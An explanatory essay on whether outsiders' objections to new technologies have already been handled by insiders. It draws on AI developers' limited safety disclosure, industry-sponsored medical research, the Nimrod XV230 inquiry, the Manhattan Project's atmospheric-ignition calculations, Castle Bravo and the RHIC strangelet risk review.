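# When Outsiders Spot Risks That Insiders Missed in AI and Technology

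## What it means for insiders to have already handled an objection

When a company, laboratory or government builds a new technology, people with no part in the work often object that it could fail or do harm. Some of these objections occur to people within a minute of reading about a product, and they have to guess whether the builders thought of the problem too. If they always trust the builders, they will ignore some correct warnings, but if they never do, they will spend a lot of time on problems that engineers solved years ago. The same question has long come up in aviation, medicine and nuclear power, and it now comes up constantly with artificial intelligence (AI), where the companies that build the most capable systems also run many of the tests on them.

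An insider is a person or organization that builds, runs or formally approves the technology and can see its non-public analysis. An outsider is anyone without that role. Outsiders include laypeople and users, but also rival firms, academics and independent reviewers, so an outsider may know a great deal. An objection is a claim that the technology can fail or do harm in a specific way; general unease does not count.

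Real anticipation means that insiders analysed the objection before anyone outside raised it, that their analysis answers it, and that the analysis shaped what they did. Assumed anticipation is the belief, without evidence of such an analysis, that insiders must have dealt with the objection. That belief can be correct, but it is based on the insiders' reputation rather than on knowledge of their work.

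### Four possible states

Suppose that a firm sells a battery for storing solar power at home, and a customer objects that it will overheat in a closed garage in summer. The firm could be in any of four positions:

- Handled: two years before launch, engineers ran the battery at garage temperatures, saw it overheat and added a switch that cuts the power at 50°C.
- Partly handled: the engineers tested one battery in a hot garage, but many customers install two side by side.
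- Known but not acted on: a technician reported swollen cells after a hot test, and the firm shipped the battery before any manager read the memo.
- Missed: the firm ran every test in an air-conditioned laboratory, and nobody thought about garages.

On launch day, the customer cannot tell the firm that fitted the switch from the firm that never thought about garages, because neither brochure mentions the subject. The careful engineers left it out either because they considered the problem solved or because the details would help a competitor. Both firms can answer a complaint by saying that they take heat very seriously.

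Readers of AI companies' documents are in much the same position. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) notes that public information rarely gives the precise conditions of a test or shows whether a company softened or withheld bad findings. It also acknowledges that many details relevant to safety and security are legitimately confidential, so a company's silence about a problem is, by itself, poor evidence that the company neglected it.

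Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, measured some of this lack of reporting. They scored 186 reports that developers had published with their models and 248 later sources, mostly by third parties, from 0 to 3 for how much detail each gave on subjects such as bias, privacy and environmental cost. The developers' reports averaged 0.77 and the third-party evaluations 2.64. The researchers then interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that staff do consider bias "to a reasonable extent", but that in the current political climate "it's something we downplay". Another said that companies leave out environmental costs because they do not want to look bad. For privacy, the researchers attributed much of the gap to a lack of reliable methods. An omission can therefore mean that the developer did the work but did not report it,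 had an embarrassing result, or had no way to measure the impact. Ten interviews are not many, and the scores measure what developers reported, which may differ greatly from what they tested.

### The case for deference

Insiders usually have more data, time and relevant training than their critics. The battery engineers may have worked on heat for three years, while the customer has thought about it for a minute.

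In *Cocktail party ideas*, Dan Luu describes a case from a job at Centaur, a chip maker. A doctoral student in computer architecture, close to finishing at a top school, asked why Centaur didn't "staple two cores together" as its larger rivals had done. The student called adding a second core, the part of a processor that carries out instructions, an easy win. Centaur's engineers had already been working on the change for more than a year. A second core complicates the chip's memory system, and Luu estimates that it at least doubles the effort of testing and verifying the design. The student badly underestimated the job despite having expertise in the right field. Luu argues that people with a shallow view of a subject assume the subject is as simple as their view of it. Luu also cites an experiment in which the psychologist Rebecca Lawson asked 94 people to draw a working bicycle. Sixty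 made at least one error so gross that the drawing didn't resemble a bicycle.

Outsiders misread organisations as well as machines. In *Insider amnesia*, Sean Goedecke argues that speculation about what happens inside a technology company "is almost always wrong", even when it comes from software engineers. For example, commenters blame product managers for a decision that engineers pushed through over the managers' resistance. Or they blame a failure on careless use of AI, when engineers wrote most of the system before AI coding tools existed and have not touched it since. Goedecke adds that engineers who laugh at outsiders' theories about their own employer will happily theorise about other companies.

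It is easy to generalize from this that if experts seem to be making a simple mistake, they probably have reasons the critic cannot see. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, rejects such arguments in *Inadequacy and Modesty*, where he calls them "modest epistemology".

The evidence for such a rule is weaker than its popularity suggests. Luu and Goedecke offer anecdotes, and both write as insiders who have heard too many bad guesses. Their examples also involve guesses that outsiders can't check. Goedecke's commenters, for instance, were explaining why a company did something. The customer with the garage is making a claim about what the battery does, which anyone with a thermometer can check. Deference to insiders seems well justified when an outsider speculates about a firm's reasons, but much less so when the outsider describes a fault that other people can reproduce.

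### The case against deference

Insiders do not always understand their own product. Goedecke's companion essay *Nobody knows how large software products work* describes companies where only a handful of people, and sometimes nobody, can say whether a certain type of customer has access to a certain feature. Every new feature interacts with the old ones, and the software changes faster than anyone can document it. Some of its behaviour comes from default settings that no one thought much about, so the people who write the documentation are discovering how the system works for the first time. When managers reorganise teams, they often destroy the old teams' unwritten knowledge. The two essays are compatible, because an outsider's theory about a firm can be wrong even when the firm's own staff don't have the right answer.

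A company's survival also doesn't prove that it is well run. Luu's *Why is it so hard to buy things that work well?* disputes the popular belief that competition would have put any firm with a major inefficiency out of business.

Expertise is also narrow. Ballantyne, in *Epistemic Trespassing*, uses the title phrase for experts passing judgement in a field where they lack competence, and argues that we should doubt their reliability there. This warning applies most obviously to a technology's critics, but it also applies to its builders. Ballantyne calls some questions "hybridized" because a good answer needs skills and evidence from several fields. *On “Epistemic Trespassing” and Intellectual Modesty* gives the example of moving America's electricity grids to renewable power, which requires infrastructure engineering and climatology, among other subjects. An expert in only one of these subjects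 knows more than a layman but is still trespassing. Many safety questions are hybridized too. A battery chemist knows how cells behave at 50°C, but has no special knowledge of whether families stack boxes against the air vents.

Incentives can bias even experts' judgement, as researchers have found in medicine. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review of 75 papers, compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The industry-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked and 1.34 times as likely to reach conclusions in its favour. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. The usual checks for bias, such as whether researchers hid the allocation of patients to treatments, did not explain the difference. The reviewers had only four papers on harms and could not establish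 a difference either way.

In newer data, *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* also found that results favoured the sponsor in 92.1% of 303 trials funded by industry alone, against 80.1% of 106 trials with mixed funding. Some of this gap may be innocent, since firms prefer to pay for trials of products they expect to work. But Cochrane's reviewers conclude that there is an industry bias that standard assessments miss, so reading the methods section of an insider's analysis may not be enough to judge it.

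The last reason for doubt is that each person may assume someone else checked. If one inspector finds 70% of faults and a second, equally good and fully independent, checks the same items, together they find 1 − 0.3², or 91%. A third would raise that to 97.3%. But these figures assume independent checks, and people who know that a colleague has already looked don't check independently. They put in less effort, which psychologists call social loafing.

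Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested this with 42 students who searched pictures of circuit boards for defects. Half worked alone. The others received boards that a robot had apparently inspected first, with its findings marked in red. The robot's marks were correct for the first three rounds, but in the fourth it missed five defects. People who worked alone found an average of 4.2 of those five, compared with 3.3 for people who worked after the robot. The second group still searched nearly the whole surface of each board and rated their own effort as high, so they looked at the defects but took in less.

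A later pair of experiments suggests a partial remedy, which is to hide the first inspector's marks from the second. In *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024), people searched images in pairs, one after the other. Second inspectors who could see their partner's marks searched for less time than the first inspectors did, but those who could not see them showed no sign of loafing. In both versions, two inspectors still found more than one person alone. These were small laboratory studies of dull visual tasks, but they give some reason to expect the same slackening in an engineering firm. It could go further there, because three departments may each believe that another one tested the battery in a garage when none of them did.

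Something similar happened with the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, just after refuelling in the air. Leaking fuel had reached a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, Haddon-Cave (2013) looked back on the official inquiry he had led. The design had put fuel at risk of touching pipes at 400 degrees since the 1960s, and leaks in the 1970s and 1980s had alarmed no one. The sociologist Barry Turner had described the same slow build-up of disregarded signs in earlier disasters. The Nimrod had a safety case, a structured written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, but the people who wrote it missed obvious risks. According to passages from the inquiry's report quoted in the London Review of Books, they took nearly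 four years and spent more than £400,000, and most of those involved assumed throughout that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years.

### Three questions to ask of every case

An outsider who had asked whether anyone had examined the Nimrod for fire risk would have received a truthful yes and a thick file. More useful questions are harder to satisfy:

1. What did the insiders write down, and when?
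2. Who checked it?
3. What decision did it change?

The date matters because almost anyone can produce a good answer to an objection after hearing it. A memo from before the objection shows that the insiders reached their answer on their own. The absence of a memo proves less, because people solve problems without writing about them and a firm may withhold documents. Without a memo, outsiders can't know whether the insiders had already answered the objection. Publishing the answer at the time would settle many such doubts. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026), which deals with AI models that companies use in-house, argues that disclosure lets independent parties find weaknesses the developer overlooked and leaves a record against which people can test the developer's later claims.

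The second question is about independence. The Ministry of Defence gave the Nimrod safety case to the aircraft's original manufacturers, and Haddon-Cave says people then assumed that they could relax. Outside reviews of AI systems can also lack independence. Brundage and colleagues note that developers who do let assessors see non-public information can substantially influence the timing and scope of the work and whether the results are published.

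The third question identifies sound analysis that had no effect. The battery technician's memo satisfies the first question, and a colleague may have confirmed the result, but the firm shipped the same battery it would have shipped without the memo. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds little consensus in AI on how to disclose the results of external assessments or act on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test for emerging risks and how well their safeguards work. For many AI systems, then, an outsider will get a partial answer to the first question and none to the third.

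### Famous cases are a selected sample

We can't tell from the best-known disputes between outsiders and insiders how often either side is right. People remember ignored warnings that came before disasters, but they forget the thousands of mistaken objections and never hear about the faults that engineers fixed before anyone could complain. Measuring how often outside warnings prove both new and correct would require a count that includes these less memorable cases. Famous cases are still useful because they often end in inquiries, lawsuits or opened archives, which let outsiders read the insiders' documents.

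Even accounts of who was right can change. Yudkowsky's main example of a layman judging better than the experts was his own view that the Bank of Japan's monetary policy had cost the country trillions of dollars in growth. A later post, *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria*, argues that his account contains a mistake that undermines the point he used it to make.

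## The fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere

During the Second World War, the United States ran the Manhattan Project, a secret programme to build an atomic bomb before Germany could. In 1942, three years before they had a bomb to test, some of its physicists asked whether the explosion might start a nuclear reaction in the air or the sea that would spread around the planet and kill everyone. They worked through the question and concluded that this could not happen. After the war, people outside the project began to raise the same objection, and one was still pressing it in 1975. This is one of the clearest cases of people anticipating a risk, though the surviving documents are less complete than most retellings suggest.

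### Teller's question

In July 1942 a small group of theorists met at the University of California, Berkeley, under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory. The group included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber, according to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023). An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. The group also considered a more powerful weapon, in which a fission bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused. Fusing light nuclei also releases energy, but it requires enormous heat because nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they must collide at great speed to fuse.

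Air is mostly nitrogen, which is also a fairly light element. *Manhattan Project Astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) traces the fear to Teller, who asked at the Berkeley meeting whether a bomb could make the atmosphere fuse too. Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to visit a superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to live under the Nazis than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind".

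In a 1991 interview that John Horgan later published in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe said he had checked the idea by calculating whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react. He found this "incredibly unlikely", and Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Philip Ball, in Nautilus, cites an earlier interview in which Bethe said he had found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Teller then gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, and Bethe remembered it as settled before the first bomb test, Trinity, on 16 July 1945.

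### What the calculation showed

The fullest surviving version of the calculation is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller (Los Alamos National Laboratory report LA-602, August 1946). Like a fire, the reaction would spread only if each newly heated part of the air produced energy faster than it lost it, so the three physicists compared those two rates.

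They began with the gain. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and helium, for example, or into oxygen and carbon. The authors assumed that every reaction would release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), the yield of the magnesium reaction. A chemical reaction such as burning releases only a few electronvolts per molecule. For each nitrogen nucleus, the energy gained per second is then

½ × n × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

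Here n is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹, and v is the speed at which two of them approach each other. σ is the cross-section, the effective size of the target that one nucleus presents to another. The angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds present at a given temperature, and the half is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

Nobody had measured the reaction cross-section, σ, for nitrogen striking nitrogen. The calculation therefore used the full geometric size of the nuclei, 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), as if every contact between nuclei caused a reaction. For comparison, the measured cross-sections for neutrons hitting nitrogen peaked at about an eighth of a barn. One version of the calculation also ignored the electrical repulsion that keeps slower nuclei apart. The paper described this as a policy of "exaggerating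 the dangers" wherever the physics was uncertain.

The air would lose energy mainly through radiation. At such temperatures atoms break up into bare nuclei and free electrons. The nuclei pass energy to the electrons in collisions, and the electrons emit radiation whenever a nucleus deflects them, a process called bremsstrahlung (German for "braking radiation"). Air is so transparent to this radiation that the energy escapes. "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" calculates the rate of loss by choosing a temperature for the nuclei and finding how hot the electrons would be when they radiated energy as fast as the nuclei supplied it.

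They called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. If it is above 1, the hot air cools and the reaction dies out. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) puts the losses at about a thousand times the gains at 11 billion kelvin. But the factor shrinks as the temperature rises, because more nuclei move fast enough to overcome their repulsion. Just above 10 MeV, or roughly 116 billion kelvin, it is only about 1.6. They called this the one "disquieting feature" of their result. If the gains at that temperature had been 60% larger than they calculated, the margin would have disappeared, although their assumptions had already inflated the gains.

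A bomb cannot bring enough air to that temperature. The fast helium nuclei from the reaction travel about 57 metres through air before they stop, so they would escape from a much smaller hot region and carry their energy away. A sphere of air with a radius of 57 metres contains about 4 × 10³¹ nuclei. The paper estimates that heating it to 10 MeV would take all the energy from the complete fission of about 1,500 tonnes of bomb material, whereas the Trinity bomb contained about six kilograms of plutonium. The paper also estimates that at most 1% of a fission bomb's energy would be available to heat the air, which raises the requirement at least a hundredfold.

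They noted that a deuterium bomb might be more dangerous because it would turn less of its energy into radiation. But even if an enormous weapon heated the whole sphere, another process would cool it. In a large hot region, radiation strikes electrons on its way out and takes still more energy from them. The physicists expected this effect, a form of Compton scattering, to prevent a chain reaction in air.

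They nevertheless cautioned that some "other less simple mode of burning" might sustain itself, and that even a reaction that stopped after a few hundred metres might cause worldwide harm through shock and radioactive contamination. Because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, they called further work "highly desirable". In a 2008 essay revisited in *LA-602 vs. RHIC Review*, Yudkowsky treats the report as a sincere attempt to learn whether the danger was real, and contrasts it with a later review of particle-collider risks.

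### The outsiders of 1946

In early 1946 the US Navy was preparing to test atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, with at least one explosion under water. Percy Bridgman, a physicist who won the Nobel Prize later that year, wrote to Bethe that he worried such a blast might start a fusion reaction in the sea. Bridgman studied matter at high pressure, and he admitted in the letter that he was ignorant of nuclear physics. But he wrote that, to an outsider, the case for running "even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe" looked very weak. He also feared that if the public later learned that scientists had relied on flimsy evidence, the backlash might destroy scientific freedom. By 13 March, Los Alamos had forwarded the letter to General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project.

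Two days later the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that veterans of the project had founded, printed a public answer. In *Can Air or Water Be Exploded?*, Bethe (1946) mentioned that many scientists had written to ask about the danger, and called their concern "very well taken". The article replied with an argument that readers could follow without any secret data:

- A bomb contains far more inert material than explosive, so it heats the surrounding air or water to only about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million.
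- Even at a star's temperature, the relevant reactions take millions of years, and so are at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion.
- A star stays hot because its radiation escapes very slowly. A small volume of hot water would lose its heat to the surrounding water almost at once.

Bethe also considered whether a resonance, a narrow band of energies at which nuclei react unusually easily, could invalidate the estimate. Even the strongest possible resonance left the reaction many powers of ten too weak. He acknowledged that the comparison with stars depended partly on theories about their interiors, and insisted on a new analysis before anyone tested an improved bomb. When the hydrogen bomb became a public issue, Bethe (1950) wrote in *1950: The Hydrogen Bomb* that it couldn't ignite the air or the ocean either.

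This was a good answer to Bridgman's physics but a weaker one to the letter's other point, that even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe was hard to justify. An outsider with no training in nuclear physics could raise that objection as well as anyone, because no calculation can show how small a risk must be to be acceptable.

### Dudley's article and Livermore's answer

In November 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, raised the objection again in *The Ultimate Catastrophe*, published in the same magazine. He warned that a nuclear explosion might ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, and wanted someone to repeat the old calculations on a modern computer.

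The US energy agency asked Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, which designed nuclear weapons, for an assessment. Its director replied that December in a letter, *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). Batzel was scornful of Dudley, citing his "confusion" over "aether energy" and the Earth's gravity, but Livermore had done the calculation. Its staff simulated a source that released 375 megatons, the energy of 375 million tons of TNT, in a fraction of a microsecond. The largest bomb ever exploded, the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, released about 50 megatons. They assumed that nitrogen nuclei reacted with each other five times as readily as their geometric size would allow, and gave the other reactions cross-sections ten to a thousand times their measured values. The reactions in the air still stopped after adding less than 2.5% to the energy of the source.

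For the ocean, the simulation used a 500-megaton source and more than a hundred times the deuterium that seawater contains, and fusion added 0.006%. The reaction did not spread even in a simulated sea of pure heavy water, where deuterium replaces all the ordinary hydrogen. Batzel could also draw on evidence that LA-602 had lacked. Physicists had by then measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react near the energy needed to overcome their repulsion, and the rate fell at lower energies as theory predicted.

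Bethe replied to Dudley in the *Bulletin* in 1976. According to Yiu, Dudley then accepted some of the criticism but gave more weight to the possibility that ordinary hydrogen in the ocean would fuse. The editor ended the exchange by pointing out that this reaction needs conditions like those inside the Sun.

Three years later, two Livermore physicists published *Necessary conditions for the initiation and propagation of nuclear-detonation waves* (Weaver and Wood, 1979) in a physics journal. In this general analysis, they found that neither the atmosphere nor the oceans could sustain a spreading nuclear detonation under any circumstances. A spreading detonation required a hypothetical ocean with twenty times the real share of deuterium and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

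Dudley was wrong about the danger, and insiders had answered the article's central question three decades earlier. But the article led Livermore to run a better calculation than the one from 1946. Livermore intended Batzel's letter mainly for internal readers, so the public had little beyond Bethe's replies until the 1979 paper.

### The "three in a million" figure

Many people know this episode through the figure of three in a million, which comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. In Buck's account of a conversation with Compton, he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and the calculations put it slightly lower. Dudley repeated the figure in 1975. Others have since garbled it. A note that Horgan added to the interview with Bethe gives it as one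 in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

There are good reasons to distrust the figure. Bethe thought that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton, and said that Compton had never seen either Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Ball observes in Nautilus that many of the quotations in Buck's article match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place. The figure also doesn't seem to come from the surviving analysis. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller compared rates of energy gain and loss, which gives a ratio such as 1.6 or 1,000, not a probability.

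In the 1976 reply Bethe wrote that "ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". That fairly describes what the calculations show, but the calculations themselves could contain a mistake. Teller acknowledged something like this in a letter to the physicist Enrico Fermi in October 1945. He wrote that there was "not the remotest possibility" of a hydrogen bomb igniting the air, but that the risk had been greater at Trinity, because the physicists had then been extrapolating further from known facts. Teller wanted to build the hydrogen bomb and had a motive to make it look safe by comparison. Even so, he was one of the people who knew the problem best, and he did not describe the confidence of July 1945 as complete.

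### What the surviving documents prove

LA-602 is dated thirteen months after Trinity and five months after Bridgman's letter, so it doesn't by itself show that the insiders had their answer before the test, or even before an outsider asked. The evidence for an earlier answer is mostly indirect. Bethe's recollections are detailed, but they come from interviews about forty and fifty years later. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote a report in 1943, but a historian who found it mentioned has not been able to read it. David Hawkins, who wrote the project's official technical history in 1947, also reported that the calculations ruled out ignition. Teller referred to "careful considerations and calculations" in his letter to Fermi, several months before Bridgman's objection.

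Together, these pieces of evidence make it very likely that the theorists had settled the question before Trinity. They don't show how thorough the wartime analysis was, or whether it included the caveats of 1946.

The answer also didn't reach everyone inside the project. According to Bethe, Compton, one of the project's most senior scientists, remained worried for years. James Conant, a leading administrator of the wartime research, watched the Trinity flash last longer than expected and thought for a moment that the atmosphere had caught fire. Fermi had been jokingly taking bets on that outcome to relieve the tension. Bethe was certain it would not happen and worried instead about whether a component of the bomb would work.

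The government did not declassify LA-602 until February 1973, so for more than 26 years a sceptical physicist outside the programme could read Bethe's public summary but could not check the full argument. The known reviews also came from people with ties to the weapons programme. Gregory Breit studied the problem again in 1952, and the government kept his report secret until the day it declassified LA-602.

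The analysis's effect is also hard to judge, because the work it allowed to continue would probably have continued anyway. Compton's remark about the Nazis suggests that the project would have stopped if the analysis had reached a different conclusion, but nobody had to make that decision.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in a test called Castle Bravo. The yield was 15 megatons. Physicists had estimated about six, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *A Fireball in the Marshall Islands*, though other accounts give five.

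The bomb's fuel contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it produces tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. Los Alamos had enriched the fuel to 40% lithium-6 and assumed the remaining lithium-7 would contribute nothing. But the explosion's fast neutrons also broke up lithium-7, which supplied more fuel and left neutrons free to continue the reaction. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), an article about lawsuits over particle colliders, recounts that the blast trapped scientists in their bunkers and reached ships outside the calculated danger zone.

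The philosopher Toby Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, credits the wartime scientists with taking Teller's worry seriously when other teams might have dismissed it. But secrecy ruled out external review, and their desire for the bomb to work could have biased them. Ord argues that, with human survival at stake, the chance of a major error in the calculation should have been below 1%. Yet specialists from the same laboratory later made a major error in their calculations for Castle Bravo, despite spending longer on the problem and knowing more about fusion. Ord is therefore unsure whether the wartime scientists managed the risk successfully, even though their answer was correct.

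The comparison is useful but imperfect. Los Alamos needed an accurate number to predict Bravo's yield, and leaving out one reaction made the prediction wrong. The ignition question needed only an upper limit, so LA-602 could use pessimistic values for unknown quantities. A threefold error, as at Bravo, would have exceeded the margin of 1.6 at 10 MeV, but it would have made no practical difference at the temperatures a bomb can produce in air. One success and one failure are also too few to show how often such calculations go wrong.

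Still, pessimistic numbers don't protect against a process that the analysts have left out. Such an omission was the mistake at Bravo, and Konopinski, Marvin and Teller mentioned the possibility of one at the end of their report. Ord suggests that it might have helped to assign a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, and to have a separate group of physicists analyse the problem from scratch. The project could have done both without telling the public about the bomb, by choosing people who already had access to its secrets.

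## The fear that a particle collider would destroy the Earth

In 1999 Brookhaven National Laboratory, a US government laboratory on Long Island, was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). The machine sends gold nuclei in opposite directions around a 2.4-mile ring at 99.995% of the speed of light and collides them. Physicists hoped to recreate the hot matter that filled the universe just after the Big Bang, but some members of the public feared the collisions would destroy the Earth. As with the ignition of the atmosphere, physicists had studied part of the danger long before the public asked about it. However, they had not looked closely at the part that proved hardest to dismiss, and they had never settled how small such a risk must be to be acceptable.

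### A letter meant to reassure

Scientific American published an article about the collider in March 1999 and received many letters from worried readers. One, printed in the July issue, asked whether the machine might create small black holes that would devour the planet. The physicist Frank Wilczek, who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that it would not, but added that the collisions might produce "strangelets", lumps of a hypothetical form of matter. He mentioned the worry that a strangelet could convert everything around it into the same matter, like the fictional ice-nine that freezes all the water it touches in a Kurt Vonnegut novel. Wilczek called this disaster "not plausible", but newspapers picked up the story. In *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk*, the law professor Eric Johnson (2016) notes the irony that Wilczek seems to have started the public alarm about strangelets while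 trying to calm people about black holes.

Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked Wilczek and three other physicists, Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe and Jack Sandweiss, to review the possible disasters. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Statement on Committee Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at Brookhaven Lab's RHIC* (1999) announced their result on 6 October. Jaffe, the chair, said they had found "no credible mechanisms" for a catastrophe.

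### What physicists had checked before 1999

The panel's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, covers three dangers. Black holes were the easiest to rule out. Even with very generous assumptions, the collisions would reach only about 10⁻²² of the concentration of mass that a black hole requires.

The second danger was that empty space might not be in its most stable state. If so, a violent enough collision could tip it into another state, and the change would spread at the speed of light, destroying everything it reached. Two insiders, Piet Hut and Martin Rees, had published an analysis of this possibility in 1983, after the proposal to build RHIC and 16 years before the public asked about it. Cosmic rays, fast particles that travel through space, have been colliding with each other throughout the history of the universe. Hut and Rees estimated that about 10⁴⁷ comparable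 collisions between heavy nuclei had already happened close enough for the effects to have reached us. RHIC would add about 2 × 10¹¹ over ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a maximum risk of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Gold is much rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so counting only collisions between nuclei as heavy as gold raises the maximum to 2 × 10⁻²⁶, which is still negligible.

They had no such answer for strangelets. Jaffe and the others wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had studied the possible catastrophic consequences in detail. Yet the physicist Edward Witten had suggested in 1984 that strange matter might be stable, and experimenters had spent about 15 years searching for it, including by trying to make strangelets at older accelerators at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The panel thought those accelerators were more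 likely than RHIC to make a dangerous strangelet, and acknowledged that someone could have raised the question before those machines started running.

### How a strangelet could destroy the planet

Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, called up and down. A third kind, the strange quark, is heavier and normally decays quickly. Identical quarks cannot occupy the same state, so when many are packed together, some must take high-energy states. If some of them became strange quarks, they could occupy low-energy states instead, and this might reduce the total energy by more than the strange quarks' extra mass adds. A lump of up, down and strange quarks, called strange matter, could then be more stable than an ordinary nucleus. Ordinary nuclei would still not turn into strange matter by themselves, because many of their quarks would have to change at once.

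Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, lists five conditions for a "killer strangelet":

1. Stable strange matter exists.
2. Some range of strangelets is both stable and negatively charged.
3. RHIC's collisions can produce negatively charged strangelets that last long enough to matter.
4. A strangelet survives the collisions that slow it down in the surrounding material.
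5. It then fuses with nuclei and forms larger negative strangelets, in a reaction that continues until it has consumed the Earth.

A strangelet's charge matters because atomic nuclei are positive. Nuclei would repel a positive strangelet, which would collect electrons and behave like an unusual atom. A negative strangelet would attract a nucleus and absorb it. It would then regain its negative charge by capturing electrons, and attract another nucleus. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that the Earth might end up as a ball with a radius of about 100 metres.

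The theoretical arguments for safety address the first three conditions. Searches had found no stable strange matter anywhere. Strange quarks are heavier than the other two kinds, so strange matter should contain fewer of them, which would make its charge positive. Small lumps should be unstable because too much of the lump is surface, which is also why very light nuclei are less stable than iron. Theory also suggests that collisions between heavy nuclei are unlikely to make strangelets, especially negative ones, which need extra strange quarks. Several independent arguments would all have to be wrong for RHIC to be dangerous. Kent, a theoretical physicist at Cambridge and the most detailed critic of the safety case, reports that physicists generally find these arguments convincing. But if the first three conditions did hold, the last two would be plausible. The panel knew of "no barrier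 to the rapid growth" of a dangerous strangelet.

### The evidence from the Moon

Physicists could not calculate the properties of strange matter reliably, so the panel also looked for natural collisions like RHIC's. The Moon has no atmosphere to protect it, and its surface contains iron. Heavy nuclei in cosmic rays have been hitting that surface for about five billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon would probably have become a lump of strange matter long ago.

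To quantify this, the panel supposed that RHIC would make one dangerous strangelet in its planned ten years. They then calculated how many the Moon should have encountered at the same rate of production per collision, excluding those that would break up in the lunar soil. The answer depended on which natural collisions they accepted as comparable to gold hitting gold. "Gold" in the table means any nucleus about as heavy as gold or heavier.

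| Collisions counted on the Moon | Dangerous strangelets expected if RHIC makes one | Maximum risk implied in 1999 | Maximum risk in the revised report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, lower energy | 5 billion | 1 in 5 billion | 1 in 50 billion |
| Gold on iron, lower energy | 50,000 | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
| Iron on iron, RHIC's energy | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Gold on iron, RHIC's energy | 0.1 | No useful limit | No useful limit |

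The collisions most like RHIC's are too rare to give any assurance that RHIC was safe. The original report still said that the two middle rows left "a comfortable margin of error".

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz, who were working at CERN, found another weakness. A cosmic ray that hits the Moon throws its debris forward at nearly the speed of light, so a strangelet would probably break up before it stopped. RHIC's two beams meet head-on with equal energy, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest, in which case the Moon's survival would not show that RHIC was safe.

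Dar and colleagues instead considered cosmic rays that collide nearly head-on in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift into the gas that forms new stars and eventually destroy those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this rate, Dar and colleagues calculated that a single RHIC collision had at most a 10⁻¹⁹ chance of making a slow strangelet. Over about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions, the risk is at most 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 2 in 100 million.

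### Kent's objection

Kent accepted for the sake of argument that the limits were correct, and asked whether they were small enough. There were about six billion people in 2003, so the CERN limit allows

2 × 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 120 expected deaths.

The panel's limit of 1 in 10,000 allows for up to 600,000 expected deaths, and even the revised figure of 1 in 100,000 allows for 60,000. Kent thought the government would clearly never have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

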